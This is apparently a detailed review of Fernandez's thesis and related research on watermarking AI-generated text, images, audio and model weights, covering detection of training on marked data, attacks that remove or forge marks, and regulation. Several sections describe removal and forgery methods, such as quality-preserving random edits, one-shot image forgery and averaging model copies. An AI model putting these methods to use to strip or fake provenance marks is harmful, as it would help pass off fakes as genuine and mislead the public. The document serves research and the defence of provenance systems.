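Text marks can identify users too. The simplest way is to give each user a different key, but then the detector has to generate new random numbers for every user and every token. Fernandez instead gives all users the same list of random numbers and shifts it by a different number of places for each user, so the detector can compute all their scores together. With 10,000 users and a false positive rate of one in a million, the detector found the right user for 46% of texts with the Aaronson-Kirchner rule and 55% with a green list.

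### What the mark costs in quality

Researchers had mostly judged the quality of marked text by how predictable it was to a language model or by how similar it was to unmarked text. A wrong number in a calculation barely changes either measure, so Fernandez tested marked models on mathematics, programming and factual questions.

The Aaronson-Kirchner rule made almost no difference to scores. The smallest Llama model, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 20.5% without a mark, between 20.4% and 20.5% with this rule, and between 18.7% and 19.7% with a green list. The drop was larger in programming, where the share of problems solved on the HumanEval benchmark fell from 12.8% to 6.7% in the worst case. Scores fell less for larger models.

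Fernandez concludes that marking does not significantly affect performance. This conclusion is too generous for green lists, because the benchmarks used a bonus of only 1, at which the detector caught at most 2% of texts in the detection experiment. The bonus of 3 in the table above would probably harm performance more. The conclusion is much better supported for the Aaronson-Kirchner rule, because the detector caught up to 43% of texts at the setting used in the benchmarks.

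### Finding marked text in another model's training data

If a developer trains a model on marked text, the model picks up a slight preference for the words that the watermark favors after the same preceding tokens. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), by Sander, Fernandez and three colleagues, shows how to detect this preference. A company that marks its chatbot's answers could use the test to find out whether a competitor has trained on them, which many companies' terms of service forbid.

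The team had Llama-2-chat write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers with a green-list mark. They then fine-tuned an older model, Llama-1, on mixtures with different shares of marked text. An ordinary detector worked poorly on Llama-1's answers, because the trace is faint and appears only after token sequences that were in the marked training text.

The best test instead feeds marked text through the suspect model and checks whether each next token the model predicts is green. The trace should appear in exactly these contexts, and the test can add up weak evidence from hundreds of thousands of predictions.

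The model might also copy a pattern from the marked text it has just read. The test therefore skips any sequence of preceding tokens that has already occurred in that text. When the investigator can see only the model's answers, the test skips sequences that occur in the prompt. This rule is needed to prevent false detections. In the answers-only test, it raised the average p-value for models that had never trained on marked text from below 10^−30 to 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

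How much the test can prove depends on what the investigator has:

| Access to the suspect model | Investigator has the texts that the developer may have used | Investigator does not have them |
|---|---|---|
| Can run it and read its scores for each possible next token | p < 10^−30 with 1% marked | p < 10^−5 with 5% marked |
| Can only read its answers | p < 10^−10 with 1% marked | needs about 10% marked for p < 10^−5 |

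In the introduction to the thesis, Fernandez gives a p-value below 10^−6 for 5% marked text, but the detailed results support 10^−5. That result requires access to the model's scores, which the makers of most commercial chatbots do not provide. The investigator should know roughly what the training texts were like, for example English dialogues, but does not need the texts themselves. Without a watermark, the main alternative is to check whether the model predicts particular texts unusually well. This works only if the investigator has a collection in which at least about 2% of the texts were used in training.

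Detection also depends on how many preceding tokens the watermark uses. In an experiment where all the training text was marked, the p-value was around 10^−44 with one preceding token, 10^−10 with two, and 0.04 with four. Longer sequences recur less often, so the model has fewer chances to learn them. A company that uses four tokens to avoid repetitive writing may therefore lose the ability to detect copying. A developer can also weaken the trace by fine-tuning the model again on text written by people. In one test, this raised the p-value from about 10^−15 to 10^−8, which is still strong evidence.

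A low p-value shows that marked text was in the training data, but it doesn't show how the text got there. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* cautions that the test may not show that the developer used the marked model. Fernandez notes that the people developers pay to write training examples sometimes use ChatGPT.

*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on another model's output. Reasoning, the worked steps before an answer, is valuable training material, and the paper reports that a student trained on marked reasoning inherits a detectable trace.

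TextSeal also fixes a weakness of the Aaronson-Kirchner rule, which always gives the same answer to the same prompt when it uses a single key. TextSeal chooses between two keys at random for each token, and the detector combines the scores from both. The detector gives more weight to tokens where several options were plausible. It has to run a second language model over the text to find them, so detection takes more computation than a lookup with the key. The weighting also makes the gamma formula inexact, so Sander and colleagues replace it with a gamma distribution that has the same mean and variance as the weighted score.

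*TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) succeeded TextSeal in October. At a false positive rate of one in 1,000, it detects 8 to 22 percentage points more 100-token answers than TextSeal does, with equally varied output. That rate may be low enough for deciding which documents deserve a closer look, but it is far too high for scanning a platform's uploads automatically.

### Marking a model's weights

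A company that shares a model's weights with several clients may want to know which client leaked them. Fernandez's method gives each client a copy with different weights that behaves almost identically, without any further training. This works because many sets of weights produce the same output.

The simplest change is to reorder the model's internal units. A layer might compute

y = b₁·g(a₁x) + b₂·g(a₂x)

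where g is a fixed function. Swapping a₁ with a₂ and b₁ with b₂ changes the order of the two terms but not their sum. A second change multiplies some values by a constant in one layer and divides by it in the next. A third uses the fact that a transformer, the standard design for language models, multiplies two matrices Q and Kᵀ to decide which earlier tokens to attend to. Replacing Q with QP and Kᵀ with P⁻¹Kᵀ leaves the product unchanged, because P and P⁻¹ cancel.

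To store an identifier, the company prepares 256 changes for each chosen part of the model and applies one of them, which encodes one byte. Two bytes in each of 32 layers give a 64-byte identifier. To read a byte from a leaked copy, a program applies each of the 256 changes separately to the original weights and picks the one whose result is closest to the leaked weights. The company therefore needs both the original and the leaked weights, so it cannot use the method on a model it can reach only through a website.

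Fernandez tested the method on Llama models. The program read every byte correctly after he set half the weights to zero and after he fine-tuned the model, though he fine-tuned only one marked copy. Under strong random noise, the program read the reordering mark with 99.6% accuracy using the full matrices, but only 51% when it compared just 100 rows of each matrix to save time. Even 51% is more than enough to detect the mark, since eight matching bytes out of 64 already give a p-value of about 10^−8.

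The copies behave slightly differently because computers round the altered weights. With all three changes combined, 1.8% of predicted tokens differed from the original model's. The main weakness is that a client who knows the method can reorder the units again without harming the model. The company could then still recognise its model, but not tell who leaked it.

### Crediting training data

Fernandez ends the thesis with the harder problem of tracing a model's output back to the data that shaped it, so that the people who supplied the data can get credit. Existing methods estimate how the model would change without a given example, but they often require retraining or heavy computation, which makes them impractical for large models. Fernandez suggests putting watermarks in the training data instead, and cites a 2024 method by Asnani and colleagues that uses them to link generated images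 to concepts in the training set.

Sander and colleagues list later uses of radioactivity in work on copyright, on test questions that have leaked into training data, and on systems that look up documents before answering. These uses mainly help to establish whether someone's text was used. Dividing credit also requires measuring how much each source contributed, which the p-value of a radioactivity test cannot do. In one of Fernandez's experiments, raising the learning rate tenfold, so that each example changed the model more, lowered the p-value from about 10^−32 to 10^−58 even though the data was the same.

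## Who can remove or forge a mark, and who should be able to check for one?

A low false positive rate limits accidental errors, but it doesn't show how well a detector resists people who try to fool it. Some want to remove a mark so that an AI-generated picture passes as a photograph. Others want to forge one so that the detector attributes something to a company whose model never made it, or so that false alarms overwhelm the system. Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of watermarking for AI-generated content, add a third goal, stealing the secret key. That is harder, but an attacker who gets the key can usually remove and forge marks easily.

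### What the attacker knows

Fernandez sorts attackers by their knowledge of the system:

- **A no-box attacker** knows nothing about it and never learns whether an attack worked.
- **A black-box attacker** can submit files and see the results, for example through a web service.
- **A white-box attacker** has the algorithm and its weights.

Researchers use these labels inconsistently, and some call an attacker "black-box" who would be no-box on this list. Zhao and colleagues ask more specific questions, such as how many marked files the attacker has, how often the attacker can query the detector, and whether the detector returns a score or only a yes or no. A score helps an attacker more because it shows whether each small change is working.

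A robust mark is not necessarily secure, because an attacker can choose a change unlike any of the edits used in training. Robustness can even help a forger, because the more editing a mark survives, the more the forger can change without removing it. Someone could ask a chatbot for a harmless paragraph, then change a few words to make it defamatory and leave the mark intact.

For this reason, Zhao and colleagues call robustness "fundamentally incompatible" with strict unforgeability, which requires that only a model's exact output pass as its own. They suggest embedding one mark and running two tests on it, a tolerant one to find AI-generated content and a strict one to decide whether to blame a particular company for it.

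### Attacks on Stable Signature and AudioSeal

Fernandez attacked Stable Signature, the mark built into an image decoder, and AudioSeal, the post-hoc mark for speech. The table gives image quality as PSNR and speech quality as PESQ, and higher is better for both.

| Mark | What the attacker had | Result | Quality afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Signature | General neural compression software | Bits close to random | PSNR below 26 dB |
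| Stable Signature | The generator's own autoencoder | Mark erased | PSNR above 29 dB |
| Stable Signature | The extractor | Mark erased | Less damage than with general compression |
| AudioSeal | The detector | Detection error up by about 80% | PESQ above 4 |
| AudioSeal | The design and training data, but not the weights | Detection error up by 50% | Significantly degraded |
| AudioSeal | Many marked recordings | Detection error up by 50% | Significantly degraded |

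Stable Signature itself lowers the PSNR to about 30 dB, so a result of 29 dB means little further damage. At 26 dB, however, the squared error is about two and a half times as large as at 30 dB. Fernandez points out that a company doesn't have to release its original autoencoder, the network that compresses and reconstructs images. But a company that builds on a public autoencoder, such as Stable Diffusion's, cannot keep it secret.

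The attacker with many marked recordings had over 80,000 eight-second clips, or nearly 180 hours of speech. This was enough to train a classifier that separated marked from unmarked speech perfectly, but attacks designed against that classifier were much less effective against the real detector. Fernandez concludes that a company can publish its training code but should keep the detector's weights secret. The AudioSeal experiments tested removal but not forgery.

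An attacker can also alter the generator. After heavy rounding of the decoder's weights, 99% of Stable Signature's bits were still readable. When Fernandez tried to train the mark out of the decoder, visible flaws appeared in the pictures before the mark was gone. Hu and colleagues later used a more sophisticated method to remove it with little loss of quality.

Customers can also combine their copies of a generator. When Fernandez averaged two copies, the bits on which their signatures agreed survived and the others became random. Two random 48-bit signatures agree on about 24 bits, and each would match about half of the other 24 by chance, so each customer's signature would match about 36 bits in total. Keeping false alarms under one in a million requires 41. Fernandez suggests using traitor-tracing codes, identifiers designed to expose at least one culprit even after customers pool their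 copies.

### Is removal tolerable?

Fernandez accepts that attackers can remove watermarks but doesn't think this defeats the purpose of watermarking. Removing a watermark always damages the content, unlike deleting metadata. Criminal organisations and hostile states can train their own generators without marks, so watermarking won't stop them. The aim is to dissuade "99% of the population" by making removal difficult and deliberate, and perhaps illegal. Fernandez borrows the motto "keep honest people honest", which Hollywood used for copy protection in the 2000s.

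A team led from Harvard proved a result that conflicts with part of this argument. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase it without significantly reducing quality. A weak watermark resists only specified changes, such as the replacement of a certain share of the words. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

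- **The attacker can judge quality.** Given a prompt x and an answer y, the attacker can compute a score Q(x, y) for how good the answer is.
- **The attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality.** Repeated changes must also be able to reach the whole range of good answers reasonably quickly.

The attacker starts from the marked answer y and makes one small change after another, keeping a new version y′ only if Q(x, y′) ≥ Q(x, y). After enough changes, the result is close to a random choice from all the good answers. If the detector's false positive rate is one in a million, almost none of those answers can carry the mark, so the chance of detection falls towards one in a million. The attacker doesn't need to know the key or which method the company uses. The attack works partly because of the low false positive rate that Fernandez values in watermarks.

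Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on three text watermarks. For a green list, the average Z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6, which would escape even a detector with a false positive rate of 5%. GPT-4 rated the altered answers slightly worse than the originals, averaging about −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1, although this average includes only the successful attacks. They also report removing Stable Signature's mark with minor damage. Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023) describe the attack in *Watermarking in the Sand* as a proof of concept that is neither perfect nor very efficient.

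Fernandez and Zhang and colleagues disagree mainly about what counts as damage. Fernandez compares the attacked file with the original, whereas Zhang and colleagues ask only whether the attacked version is still a good response to the prompt. A student who needs an essay may not care which essay it is, as long as it would get the same grade. Someone reposting a particular film needs that film, so the theorem is less of a threat to watermarks that a platform uses to recognise copies.

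The two assumptions are also open to question. A prompt with only one right answer gives an attacker no range of good answers to explore, but it also leaves the generator no freedom to add a mark. Edelman and colleagues expect attackers to find it easier to judge quality as models improve. An attacker could even ask the watermarked model to judge, because a yes-or-no answer is too short to carry a mark.

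Fernandez's 99% is an aspiration rather than a measured result. It depends on watermarks remaining difficult to remove, and one skilled person can write a program that makes removal easy for everyone else. People who want unmarked content may not even need to remove a watermark. Fernandez notes in his thesis that open models usually match the quality of closed ones within a year, and people using open models can often skip the watermark.

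The two sides mostly agree about ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues think weak marks can help keep AI output out of training data and make misinformation harder to produce. Zhao and colleagues expect that most users won't try to remove a mark. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* similarly concludes that watermarks can identify most content from popular models but will be of limited use when the stakes are high. Platforms can also combine evidence from many posts by one account. Fernandez cites work by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, who could still detect marked text after strong paraphrasing if they had enough of it. Combining evidence helps only if the attack leaves some trace of the mark, which the full attack in the theorem would not.

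Watermark removal is tolerable if the goal is to label most routine AI output. It is a much more serious problem in an exam or an election, where the people who most need to be caught have a strong reason to remove the mark.

### Forging a mark from one picture

Fernandez thought that forgery might be a bigger problem than removal, but described it as "considerably difficult" without white-box access to the embedder or extractor. Within a year, Fernandez co-wrote a paper that showed otherwise for several systems. *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to copy a mark from a single marked image onto other images, without access to the embedder or extractor and without feedback from a detector. This is a no-box attack by the thesis's definitions.

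Earlier forgery methods needed hundreds or thousands of pictures with the same hidden message. The new method uses a single network, trained only on ordinary photographs and artificial distortions, that works against different watermarks. The team tested it on four post-hoc systems, including Adobe's TrustMark and Meta's own Video Seal. In the table, bit accuracy is near 100% after a successful forgery and near 50% after a successful removal.

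| Mark | Bit accuracy after forgery | Bit accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|
| CIN | 100% | 82% |
| MBRS | 83% | 64% |
| Video Seal | 83% | 49% |
| TrustMark | 61% | 60% |

A forgery that matches 83% of the bits would easily fool a detector. MBRS carries 256 bits, and if each bit behaved like a fair coin flip on unmarked images, the chance of that many matches would be below one in 10^26. In a talk, Fernandez gives 80% as an example of a detection threshold, and the average forgery would pass it for every system except TrustMark.

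The forgeries reduce image quality. Their average PSNR was about 31 dB, which corresponds to a typical change of seven steps on the 0–255 brightness scale, compared with one step for a good watermark. The method can also blur fine textures such as the surface of water. A careful viewer might notice these changes if they had the original for comparison.

TrustMark resisted forgery better, possibly because both its embedder and its extractor depend heavily on the picture. Video Seal's embedder also adapts the mark to each picture, but its extractor depends little on the picture and accepts a mark taken from another one. Souček and colleagues therefore recommend training extractors to reject transplanted marks, though they did not test this.

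The method doesn't work on semantic watermarks, which change what a picture depicts. But the paper cites work by Müller and colleagues, who have used other methods to remove and forge semantic marks in images from diffusion models.

These results matter most for Fernandez's proposal that cameras and phones should mark genuine photographs. A forged "genuine" mark makes a fake look authentic, which is worse than a forged "AI-generated" mark discrediting a real picture. Cryptographic signatures are much safer, because a valid signature for one file doesn't work on another. A camera watermark would help recover the signed record after a screenshot, but it should not count as proof of authenticity by itself.

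### Who should run the detector?

Everyone would benefit from being able to check for a mark, but public checking also helps attackers. Anyone who downloads a detector can mount a white-box attack, and a web service that answers unlimited queries lets people test their attacks. If the provider keeps the detector private, the public has to trust its results. Fernandez calls the provider "both judge and jury" in that case and would prefer trusted, independent bodies to control detection, though it is unclear who they would be or who would oversee them.

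Zhao and colleagues point out that, with many existing methods, a dishonest provider could fabricate evidence by taking a picture made by someone else and constructing a key under which the picture appears to carry the provider's mark. For some methods, the provider could prevent this by publishing a commitment in advance, a cryptographic record that fixes its key without revealing it.

Privacy is another reason for caution. If a generator hides the user's identity in every picture, anyone who can read the mark could find out who runs an anonymous account that posts them. Zhao and colleagues warn that organisations already use hidden differences between copies of an email to find whistleblowers.

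Cryptography offers two possible ways out:

- **Asymmetric watermarking** uses separate keys for embedding and detection. Anyone can check for the mark with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can add it. Ideally, only that person could remove it as well.
- **Zero-knowledge detection** lets the company prove that a file carries its mark without revealing how to find, remove or forge it. The company and the person checking exchange messages under a protocol that makes a false claim extremely unlikely to succeed.

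Asymmetric methods exist for text. Fairoze and colleagues embed a digital signature in a language model's output, and a forger would have to copy a large share of consecutive words from genuine marked text. But Zhao and colleagues report that current methods with unforgeable public checking are either not very robust or too slow, and they don't know whether a method can efficiently combine public checking with strong robustness. Fernandez also attributes the limited use of both approaches to the amount of computation they need, and calls the methods "very mathy". Zero-knowledge detection also requires the company to take part, so the company can refuse to answer, although it can't secretly invent a positive result.

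Some uses need less protection. A company that only wants to keep its own output out of training data, and has little reason to fear attackers, could publish the key. In June 2026, Fernandez was still asking how best to protect a public detection service and whether an open-source extractor was possible.

### Marks that nobody reads

In their 2024 position paper, *What Lies Ahead for Generative AI Watermarking*, Fernandez and colleagues write that robustness is "not truly problematic". They urge researchers and regulators to work instead on how people should use and trust detection results, and on how different companies' systems can work together. The thesis gives the example of Suno, which watermarked the music its AI generated, although Facebook, X, Spotify and YouTube did not look for the mark at the time.

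A mark is of little use if nobody reads it, as the position paper argues, but interoperability and security are harder to separate than the paper suggests. For Facebook to recognise Suno's songs, Suno must either share its detector, which creates more opportunities for a leak, or answer a huge number of queries. Fernandez makes this connection in his 2026 talk, where he raises cross-industry detection under the heading of white-box attacks.

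Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to ensure that their systems' output is "marked in a machine-readable format". The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December. The Act's explanatory text mentions both watermarks and cryptographic methods as possible techniques, although Fernandez describes the duty in his talk as compulsory watermarking. The duty falls on the companies that provide generators, so it doesn't solve the problem of platforms that fail to read the marks. A program needs the key to read a green-list mark in text, so the mark may be machine-readable only to its maker.

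Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, warn that current watermarking could amount to "symbolic compliance". They argue that companies have little incentive to use robust marks that outsiders can audit, and they call for common standards, audits and enforcement. Their argument supports Fernandez's emphasis on governance but not the view that robustness can wait, because an auditor would need to know how much editing a mark should survive.

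Fernandez's thesis quotes AB 3211, a California bill, on labels for social networks, and the 2026 talk still lists a later version among current regulations, but the bill never became law. Zhao and colleagues report that the State Senate rejected it. The governor signed a different bill, SB 942, which was due to take effect in 2026. It requires providers to put hidden disclosures in AI-generated images, video and audio, and to offer the public free-standing tools that detect them. It does not cover text. Each tool has to recognise only its own provider's output, so someone with a suspicious picture might have to try one tool after another. Even if every tool gave a negative result, the picture could still have come from a generator that adds no mark.

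Responsibility for watermarking open models is also unclear. Fernandez asks whether the person who uploads a model should have to watermark it, or whether sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face should require a watermark. A hosting site is easier to regulate than thousands of anonymous uploaders, and it could refuse models whose output carries no recognised mark. But it would need a detector for each kind of mark, and users could still alter a model after downloading it. For language models, Zhao and colleagues consider putting a mark in the weights promising but technically difficult.

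Even a well-run labelling system can mislead people. If a social network labels the AI-generated pictures it detects, users may assume that the others are genuine, which Fernandez calls a "rebound effect". An unlabelled picture may come from an unknown generator, have lost its mark, or be a real photograph with a false caption. Platforms would need to tell users that a missing label doesn't show whether a picture is real.
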